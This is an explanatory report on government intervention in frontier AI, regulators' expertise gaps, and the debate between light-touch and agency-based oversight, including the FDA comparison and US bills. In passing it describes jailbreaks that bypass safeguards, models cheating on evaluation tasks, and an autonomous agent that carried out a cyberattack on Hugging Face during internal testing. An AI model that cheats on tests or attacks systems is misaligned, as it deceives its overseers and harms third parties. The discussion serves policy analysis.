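# Government intervention in frontier AI and the expertise of regulators

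## How governments intervene in frontier AI, and what a competence gap is

Governments intervene in frontier AI by learning about the most capable AI models, testing them, delaying their release or taking them off the market. In 2026, the European Union began to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, Illinois enacted the first American law that requires developers to hire outside auditors, and the US Commerce Department used export law against two models already available to customers. Each measure requires a technical judgement by someone in government or someone the government trusts, but the bodies that make these judgements often have few specialists, little money or no legal power.

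### Models, tests and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in existence, so the models that qualify change as better ones appear. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as examples from March 2025, but newer models soon overtook both. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). Its list of other frontier developers includes Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

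An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold up. A tester might place a model inside a simulated company network and record how far it breaks in, or ask it a graded series of questions about handling dangerous microbes. Red teaming is a less scripted kind of test in which people look for weaknesses and ways to misuse the model.

Safeguards are features that a developer adds to prevent misuse, such as training that makes the model refuse certain requests, or a second program that screens its answers. A jailbreak is a trick that gets past them, sometimes just an unusually worded request. A jailbreak found after release gives people access to capabilities that the developer meant to keep from them, without making the model any more capable. An official who hears of one has to find out what the model can do without the safeguard, and whether older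 models can already do the same.

### Forms of intervention, from the mildest to the strongest

Required disclosure is the mildest form of intervention. A developer must publish information or give it to the government, which need not judge the model. Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). California and New York have disclosure laws too. The law firm Cooley (2026) points out that under all these laws, the state relies largely on documents the developer wrote.

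In voluntary testing, a developer can choose whether to let a public body examine its model. The American scheme rests on Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The White House shortened this period from the 90 days in an earlier draft after industry objected, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified benchmark of their hacking ability. Google and Microsoft had already agreed to give the government access before the order, the Washington Examiner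 reported in *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

Britain also tests models by agreement with their developers, but this access proved fragile in autumn 2026. Press reports in September said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was over. The testers wrote that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October, a minister said that testing of the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, was under way, according to The Indian Express in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

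Under a mandatory audit, the developer cannot choose whether to be audited. The one American example is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor of Illinois signed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 but requires no audits until 1 January 2028. The engrossed bill (the text before signature), published by the Illinois General Assembly, applies the requirement to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the act, including whether it has followed its own safety framework, but nobody has to decide whether the model is safe enough. The auditor may see unredacted material, while the state receives a redacted report.

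Illinois asks for auditors with proven competence and no financial interest in the developer. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would add a federal licence for the auditing organisations, according to DLA Piper (2026). That would make them private verifiers, which are non-government organisations that the state licenses or recognises and that check a developer against a standard.

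Under an approval regime, a product may not be released until a public body has judged the evidence about it, as with new medicines. No statute in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union creates such a regime for frontier models, and the June executive order expressly disclaims any licensing or preclearance requirement. In practice, however, releases have moved closer to needing approval. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and launched it broadly after the administration gave what Axios called a green light. Both the Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), treat this as de facto licensing. Their reading depends partly on timing, since OpenAI agreed two weeks after the government had acted against Anthropic. OpenAI's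 announcement mentions only a request.

Governments can intervene to withdraw a model that is already in use. In the EU, the Commission has had statutory power since 2 August 2026 to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. American law has no provision written for this purpose, but on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department achieved a similar result with an export control, a legal restriction on transferring goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Its letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign national could use the company's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic then shut both off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the letter unprecedented. According to Cyber Security News, the letter invoked the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its provision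 on emerging technologies.

In state-led development, which goes further, the government owns, directs or jointly runs the building of frontier models. No leading developer is currently an example of this; all those on the Center for American Progress's list are companies.

### Three public bodies

CAISI is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the AI Safety Institute until a reform that NIST (2025) announced, and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, after the president ordered agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". It tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). It cannot compel a company to submit a model or hold one back.

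The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, but has no regulatory powers and no statutory right of access to any model.

The European Commission established the EU AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, inside its directorate-general responsible for communications networks and technology. The Office can request information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes these powers as a fallback for when technical talks with the provider do not suffice.

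The bodies with power over models here are not the ones with experience testing them. Some in Britain defend this separation. The Society for Computers and Law reports in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* that the committee wants a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could delay or prohibit a model's deployment, with UK AISI supplying the evidence. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued in 2024 that the testers should remain a scientific body and resist becoming a regulator.

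### What a competence gap is

A competence gap is the difference between what a public body must understand to do its task well and what its staff and advisers understand. Its size depends on the task as much as on the staff. An office that collects transparency reports must know what to ask for and notice when an answer is missing. Officials who approve releases must judge whether the evidence supports the developer's claims. Officials who withdraw a model may have to make the same judgement within days, on partial information, while customers depend on the product.

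A regulator's lack of expertise is easy to confuse with a lack of resources or power. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary in *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*, the Tony Blair Institute's 2024 report found that British regulators such as Ofcom, which oversees communications, often lack all three for dealing with AI. These shortages can also occur separately. The Commons committee regards UK AISI as a centre of expertise but lists the lack of power to halt an unsafe model among ten critical weaknesses.

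Some comparative evidence suggests that governments have found it easier to set up offices than to equip them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found most relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and verifying compliance. The assessment drew on public documents, so it measures what countries have announced and only indirectly what their officials know.

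A regulator may fail to understand four things, one of which is how models work and how people test them. A model's score depends on the test set-up. Giving a model tools can expose risks that testing the model alone would not reveal, and models sometimes cheat on the tasks, a problem CAISI discusses in a research post. An official who cannot rerun a test will struggle to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. Recruiting experts closes only part of this gap, because developers lack some of the same knowledge. Bommasani and colleagues note that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation.

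Regulators also need expertise in the field in which the harm would occur. The Illinois bill, for instance, excludes from "catastrophic risk" any risk from information that the public can already get elsewhere in substantially similar form. Applying that exclusion to a model's answer about a virus requires a biologist who knows the literature, because an expert in neural networks would be guessing. Similarly, it takes a security specialist to judge whether a software flaw that a model has found would help an attacker.

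Regulators also need to know how the companies operate, including who can overrule a safety team, when staff start to use a new model internally, and what employees feel free to report. Former employees told the Commons committee about commercial pressure and contracts that discourage people from raising concerns. Operational facts can matter just as much. The American letter of 12 June restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so the restriction led to a shutdown for all users. Anyone who drafts such an order needs to know about that limitation, whether or not officials foresaw it in this case.

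The last skill is making a lawful and defensible decision. The regulator must have the legal authority to act, keep a record of the evidence and give reasons that will survive a challenge in court. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes argue that agencies have plenty of people with this kind of experience but too few technologists, and that the two groups should work side by side. Nay and Paredes work for an AI company, Norm Ai, and want rules that speed adoption, but their distinction between the two kinds of expertise is useful even to readers who don't share that aim. A researcher who joins government straight from a laboratory is likely to understand the technology but lack the legal and administrative experience.

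### How a gap can change a decision

The most obvious result of a competence gap is a missed danger. Testers ask the wrong questions, or accept a low risk score from a badly designed test, and a harmful model is released. The opposite error is blocking a harmless product, for example because a jailbreak alarms someone who does not know that the information it reveals is already in textbooks. A regulator that cannot tell the two cases apart can become stricter or more lenient, but this reduces one error only by increasing the other. With better knowledge, it can reduce both. Missed dangers are also easier to see, because they may lead to an accident and an inquiry, while the benefits of a product that was never released are hard to count.

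Regulators who lack the expertise to judge a model directly often use a crude measure instead. The Illinois bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, and a lawyer can check it without testing the model. But the amount of computation used in training doesn't always match a model's ability. Extra computation while a model is answering can make it much better at hard problems, and the Illinois count excludes that computation. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and want governments to be able to revise them or replace the metric altogether. The American executive order instead tests for capability directly. This requires far more expertise, and Slaughter and May warn that developers may have little idea where the threshold lies because the benchmark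 is classified.

A regulator that can't check a company's claims itself may just repeat them. The Commons committee found that British safety decisions already work much like this, with companies applying different thresholds and judging for themselves whether they have met them. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can result from dependence on the industry's information, as well as from money, careers and a shared outlook. Dependence on information can lead to capture without any bad faith, because if only the developer's employees can interpret a test result, their interpretation becomes the official one by default.

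Finally, the decision can pass to officials who have influence but no technical staff. Slaughter and May note that Amazon's worries about Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly reached the government through Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was not directly responsible for AI testing. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, blamed a failure to prepare. He told Politico, in remarks reprinted by PYMNTS, that there had been "no hiring of experts" and that the result was an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. Khan served the other party, and the lack of experts may not be the whole explanation. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) interprets the executive order as reflecting this administration's preference for governing through broad executive discretion. On that view, the president might still have left the decision to a trusted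 cabinet member even with a full staff of specialists.

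## The case for keeping the government's role small

A government that lacks experts can hire them or take on fewer decisions that require them. Supporters of the second approach want the state to rely on existing law, companies' liability for harm, and voluntary testing. They argue mainly that officials cannot know enough to steer a technology that changes every few months. They add that officials with power over releases would be slow, would write early mistakes into law, and would eventually use that power for political ends.

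David Sacks, an entrepreneur who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026, is one of the best-known proponents of this view. Analysts at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, have developed much of the argument.

### Dispersed knowledge

The argument from knowledge goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that whether one authority or many separate people should plan an economy depends on who has the relevant knowledge. Much of that knowledge is about particular circumstances, such as an idle machine or surplus stock that could cover a shortage, rather than science, and it goes out of date quickly. To pass it to a central board, people would have to turn it into statistics, which lump together things with important differences. Hayek therefore wanted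 to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who would learn about the rest of the economy from prices. For example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users everywhere economise without knowing why.

The same argument applies to AI. A developer's engineers know how a model behaves with a particular safeguard, and a hospital that uses the model knows what it would lose if the model were unavailable for a day. A regulator would learn both late and in summary. But Hayek conceded that a group of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command *scientific* knowledge, though someone would still have to choose them. Whether a model can break into a well-defended network looks more like a scientific question than a matter of local knowledge, such as where idle machines are. Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right*, which defends mandatory review, treats hacking ability as a testable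 criterion for this reason.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, makes a more pessimistic version of this argument. Its *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that if developers with full access to their own models cannot predict or eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, a government programme can hardly certify a model as safe. Its certificate would give "at most a false sense of security". Hayek thought the knowledge existed but was scattered, while AEI's argument implies that nobody has it. In that case, a developer's decision to release a model is no better informed than a government's decision to certify it.

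Prices don't reflect harm to strangers unless the company responsible has to pay for it, which liability is meant to ensure. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks wants to discipline AI companies through product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products, rather than through an approval regime. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to use what it knows about its own model to prevent it, and officials don't need that knowledge first. Weil, Arnold and Bullock, in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, likewise consider liability well suited to uncertain conditions, with insurance as a complement. They also warn against safe harbours, which shield companies from liability, while the size of the risks is unknown.

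Liability works least well for the largest harms. A company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of damages gives it no additional reason to prevent harms that exceed that amount. A victim must also be able to trace the harm to a particular model.

### Slow reviews and lasting mistakes

Even a well-informed regulator's knowledge may be out of date by the time it issues a decision. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) contrasts model development cycles, often measured in months, with the Federal Aviation Administration's safety reviews of new aircraft, which take five to nine years. A government review does not have to take that long, however. The American executive order of June 2026 allows the government 30 days, and Sacks welcomed the cut from 90 days because companies could then take part without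 delaying their releases.

Rules can also make a bad guess hard to correct. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November Sacks objected to a proposed safety threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, about a hundredth of what developers use for leading models. Such a rule would burden small developers whose models nobody considers at the frontier. According to an essay on the legal site Lawfare, laws also tend to stay in force unless they contain an expiry date, so a policy meant as an experiment becomes permanent. Legislators can partly address this by adding expiry dates or letting an agency revise the threshold, but the agency would then need staff who notice when the threshold is out of date.

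Another argument is that having a poorly informed regulator is worse than having none. A review is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents outweighs the compliance costs, the delay to useful models and any drop in caution once people see an official certificate. A regulator who can't tell a dangerous model from a harmless one prevents little harm but still causes these problems. AEI notes that compliance costs are high before a product has earned anything, which favours established companies. Sacks is concerned about competition with China. He said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so every month counts. On those figures, a 30-day wait would use up between a ninth and a sixth of the lead, but only if the developer stopped work on its next model during the wait, which the executive order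 does not call for.

Some supporters of regulation agree that regulators lack expertise. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, that governments often don't know what questions to ask, and that rules which ignore the industry's knowledge could do active harm. Chilukuri still concluded that government must act urgently and narrow the gap in its knowledge as it goes. The cost argument can't settle the disagreement between Chilukuri and Sacks, because it assumes that the regulator stays ignorant.

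### The argument from political abuse

The fear of political abuse applies even to expert regulators, and a very capable regulator might make the abuse worse. Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute argues in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (2026) that if a company cannot earn money from a model until the government approves it, officials can demand concessions. At first they may ask for guardrails against cyberweapons, but a later administration may ask why the model disagrees with its policies.

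Loesel's example is China. In 2022 the government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. In 2023 it required all public generative AI services to undergo security assessments and register before launch. Regulators then began withholding approval until a model satisfied them on ideology as well as safety, so registration became a form of licensing. This is a reasonable warning about how such powers grow, but China already censored its internet, and American companies can challenge officials in independent courts.

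Sacks predicts a similar course in the United States. In remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), he described a federal AI department that would review every frontier model and refuse release until the developer had dealt with officials' concerns about "disinformation". Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, did campaign for an agency that could block releases and order shutdowns, but its stated purpose is safety, and its use for censorship is Sacks's prediction.

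The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is stronger evidence that officials will use whatever power they have against a company they dislike. Persuasion's *We Need An AI Regulator* reports that in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who considered Anthropic too "woke", declared the company a supply chain risk, so the Pentagon and its contractors could not use its models without legal risk. According to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which suspends the measure while the case continues. But Hegseth did not need an AI regulator to act against Anthropic, and a court protected the company.

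In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute opposes an agency for AI modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which he says has imposed extra reviews on drugs for political reasons. But he thinks the informal American system may be worse. A formal agency has to tie its decisions to specific risks, publish its reasons and allow appeals, while the White House doesn't have to do any of these things. A company that never receives reasons has little basis for challenging a decision in court. Another concern, raised in a later Cato Institute essay, is that any president could punish a company for a model's lawful speech by calling the model dangerous.

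### How much government the holders accept

These writers all oppose mandatory approval but disagree about which lesser measures to allow. Sacks rejects any body that tests and approves models before release, even a private one under government supervision. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts that when AI executives proposed such a body, modelled on the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He thinks safety is up to the developers, and CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quotes him calling the public's fears "a panic".

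Loesel, by contrast, wants the government to continue testing. He proposes that developers share models that have materially new capabilities with CAISI a few weeks before release, so that officials can prepare for threats. His proposal involves no new law and gives the government no power to block a release. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) also accepts voluntary review, but warns in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that classified benchmarks could turn it into gatekeeping. Another Cato Institute analysis argues that a voluntary standard also becomes compulsory in practice once government buyers or courts start to expect it.

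Cato does want Congress to act. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), Londoño argued for a single federal statute that overrides state laws. After the November elections, he saw an opening for a light version of that statute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026). He also called the voluntary commitments that the White House and leading companies published in autumn 2026 "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026).

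Officials in the administration want few new rules for a different reason: they think they already have enough power. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, defended export controls as a way to keep companies in line and named Justice Department enforcement among many other tools. He was also sceptical of companies that ask for regulation. Cato's analysts share that scepticism but find his remarks alarming. To them, a small role means limits on what the executive may do, and Michael's position includes few such limits.

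### Existing law needs expertise too

Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that suffered a cyberattack involving OpenAI models in 2026. In an interview quoted in Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026), he said he suspects that the law on cyberattacks is largely sufficient if the authorities enforce it and adapt it to AI. His view deserves a hearing because his company was attacked, but the company also depends on open models, whose makers could least afford a heavy compliance regime. When he said he was not a judge, the interviewer replied that Delangue probably understood the technology better than most judges.

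Guidance issued by the Justice Department on 3 December 2026 shows what adapting existing law involves. It is for prosecutors who assess how companies control their AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department said it would not be a "general regulator" of AI and created no new legal obligations. But prosecutors are to ask what a company's AI is authorised to do, which tools track its risks and whether the leadership understands them. They may not accept technical permissions, or an instruction to the AI to follow the law, as sufficient proof that controls work. In the department's announcement (Department of Justice, 2026), a co-chair of its AI task force also encouraged companies to monitor AI agents in real time and welcome independent testing. A prosecutor deciding whether such monitoring was adequate faces much the same technical question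 as a safety regulator.

Courts need less foresight than a body that approves releases, which is a point in favour of relying on them. When a prosecutor brings a case, the harm has already happened, there are months to investigate, and each side can call expert witnesses. But courts act too late for a harm that nobody can reverse. The guidance also says that unplanned AI behaviour does not in itself create criminal liability, so accidents fall mostly to civil law. The Justice Department has had to organise itself even for this narrower job. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a task force, announced in November, that coordinates AI cases and draws its members from the department's own components, including the FBI.

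Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, object to regulating AI with laws written for other industries. They compare this to patching old software, where each patch works for a while but makes the next one harder. They want Congress to create an expert agency instead.

### Governments that intervene unprepared

The most serious difficulty for the small-role view is that governments may not stick to it. President Trump rescinded an order that required developers to share safety test results within hours of taking office in 2025. In June 2026 his administration restricted two of Anthropic's models. According to Michael, the export controls came within two hours of the company's refusal to withdraw a jailbroken model. Londoño found that the government relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert evaluation. Two weeks later an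 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation observed that the administration did not seem to know what standard a developer would have to meet. Mint's editorial *America should not imprison frontier AI* concluded that officials had used the only tool available.

The day after the order, Sacks publicly sided with the administration and said that the next move was Anthropic's. A few days earlier he had told Fox Business that he was open to evidence, and that if there was a real problem "we should do something about it". That position is reasonable, but it requires somebody in government who can recognise the evidence. Some of the industry's advocates of deregulation came to regret the result. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report in which executives who had backed Trump's agenda called the improvised crackdown worse than anything President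 Biden had proposed.

A government that plays a small role in ordinary times may be uninformed in a crisis. The Mint editorial notes that the Federal Reserve was created after the panic of 1907 and the Securities and Exchange Commission during the Great Depression. If AI regulation follows the same pattern, legislators will write it in a crisis, the conditions that opponents of regulation fear most. In Instapundit's *America’s AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, a blogger comments that rules written in a panic are even worse than other rules. That is an argument against hasty rules, but also a reason to do some of the work beforehand.

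Advocates of a small government role reply that officials will be tempted to use whatever capacity they have. They expect that officials who can test models will look for reasons to test more of them, and will find it hard to let a release go ahead once they have a result. Loesel thinks that a chokepoint built with good intentions will "inevitably" become a political tool for a later administration. Events in the summer of 2026 give this some support, since the government asked OpenAI to limit a release only weeks after announcing a voluntary scheme.

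The reply is a stronger argument against giving government the power to block AI models than against giving it the ability to understand them. CAISI had tested models since 2024 without becoming a licensing office, and the government acted against Anthropic under a 2018 export statute that did not depend on CAISI. Loesel himself wants to keep CAISI. If an administration will use an old statute in an emergency whether or not it has testers, doing without testers does not restrain it. Londoño proposes restraining it with a statute that covers only significant risks and subjects regulators to oversight, though someone in government would still have to judge which risks are significant.

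## The case for a public agency that can test and block models

Supporters of a public agency want it to have the power to demand evidence from developers, test models and stop a release. They accept that, in an emergency, some official will decide whether a model stays on the market. They would rather give that decision to specialists who have already studied the developer's evidence than to a minister who learned of the danger that week.

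### Who should set the public's risk

A developer that releases a model early collects the revenue, while much of the damage from a disaster would fall on people who never bought the product. A developer that waits may also lose customers to competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that his company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safety. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he also proposed legislation that would bind his competitors, including government authority to block models deemed unsafe. Large companies can afford to comply with such rules more easily than small ones, so he has a commercial interest in supporting them.

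Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). His estimate is a guess, but he is still building the technology, and most of the people who would suffer have had no say. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, argues that "no industry gets to police itself" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That is an overstatement, because American stockbrokers have a self-regulatory body, though a public agency supervises it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) cites social media as an example of what happens when Congress leaves technology companies to regulate themselves.

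Supporters also expect an agency with legal power to learn more than an adviser could. If every developer must satisfy the same agency, its staff can see and compare all the developers' test results, including failures that no company publishes. Staff who stay for years remember which reassuring test results later proved wrong. Specialists may be more willing to join and stay if their findings help decide whether a model is blocked.

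An agency can build expertise without legal authority, as UK AISI did with no power over any company. Its trouble getting access to American models in autumn 2026 supports the narrower claim that legal power protects a tester's access to evidence. Legal authority also doesn't give an agency the staff it needs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a proposed requirement making release depend on an assessment would bind only as far as CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

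### How drug approval works

The usual model for such an agency is the FDA, the American drug regulator. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, made the comparison in May 2026, when he said the administration was studying an order that would require developers to prove models safe before releasing them.

The FDA's present system owes a lot to one reviewer, Frances Kelsey. Under a 1938 law, a manufacturer could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in Europe. Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe limb defects in newborn babies. Congress abolished automatic approval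 in 1962. Since then companies have had to get the FDA's consent before selling a new drug, and to show that it is effective as well as safe.

A drug company now has to produce its evidence in stages, giving the drug to more people only once the earlier results justify it. Before it gives the drug to anyone, it sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results with a plan for human trials, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trials. Phase 1 usually tests safety and dosage in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 involves several hundred to about 3,000, often with a comparison group that receives a placebo or an existing treatment.

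The company then submits its full data. Physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists each examine the part in their field, and the statisticians can rerun the company's analysis. Inspectors may visit factories and trial sites, and the FDA can ask a committee of outside experts for advice. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the agency aims to finish a standard review within ten months of accepting the application, or six months for a priority drug.

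At the end of its review, the FDA either approves the drug or writes to the company listing what is missing. Approval comes with conditions, such as which patients the drug is for, what warnings it must carry and sometimes which further trials the company must run. After release, the company has to report adverse reactions, because the trials before approval miss some risks. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a new trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

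An equivalent system for AI might begin with the developer notifying the regulator before it first uses a new model internally. The developer would test the model for dangerous capabilities, try to break its safeguards and submit the full records. The regulator would rerun some of the tests and perhaps license the model for a small group of users at first, with a duty to report incidents. In *Check Before Launch*, the think tank Third Way suggests that CAISI could block models with unacceptably high risks and let safer ones through.

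The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under an approval regime, the developer has to show that a model is safe, so an unclear result keeps it off the market. If the government has to show that the model is dangerous instead, the same result leaves it on sale. An agency that cannot interpret the evidence will therefore tend to block harmless models in the first case and allow dangerous ones in the second.

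### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Researchers discussed licensing for frontier models well before the current bills. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues argued that these models are hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent after release, and capabilities spread. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to the government, and a way to enforce compliance, with licensing as one option. OpenAI publicly supported licensing at the time, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, before the political mood turned against regulation.

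Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the analogy with drug regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends on the results of a required minimum of experiments. They conclude that simply copying the FDA's approach would suit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed substance, but a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or change its instructions while selling it under the same name. A regulator has to decide which changes require a new review. If it reviews too few, the model in use soon differs from the one it approved, but reviewing every trivial update would waste its staff's time.

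Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harms, where nobody can list the possible outcomes or put reliable probabilities on them. The uncertainty in drug trials is more manageable. If a side effect has probability *p* in each patient, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a trial with 3,000 patients and no cases rules out rates above roughly one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If a model handled 100 million requests a day, 3,000 test runs without a failure would still be compatible with 100,000 failures a day. Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Attackers look for the requests most likely to cause a failure, so a random sample could make the model seem safer than it is.

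AI also differs from drugs in that its risks can spread beyond the user. A patient bears most of a medicine's risk and receives most of its benefit, whereas someone who uses a model to write malicious software harms strangers. A regulator can order a drug recall, but it can't recover every copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) once the developer has published them. Carpenter and Ezell also note that several organisations share the work of making and using an AI system. One company may train the model, another adapt it and a third offer it to customers, and it is unclear which should apply for approval.

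A review at release may also come too late. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) recounts that the cyberattack on Hugging Face, by an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models, began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. A regulator that examined models only just before release would not yet have seen this one. The closest parallel in medicine is the permission a company needs before its first human trial, which suggests that an AI regulator would also need to review models before companies use them internally.

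Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval altogether. They think governments could overcome some of these problems by improving their tests and learning from other forms of AI regulation first. Supporters of immediate legislation doubt there is time for that.

### Three bills in the US Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three substantial proposals for regulating frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* for the newsletter Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ mainly in who tests the models and whether developers need permission in advance.

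| Proposal | Who tests | How the government can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | Emergency order by the Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | By withholding the approval needed for release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block release or issue an emergency halt |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal backing, chiefly to preserve stronger state laws. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the July version would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a private verifier. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to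 refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines that risk to include incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The standard is sensible but hard to apply. For example, a model that is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits but might cause a $200 billion disaster would pass only if the probability of the disaster were below 10%, and no existing test could reliably distinguish a 5% probability from a 15% one.

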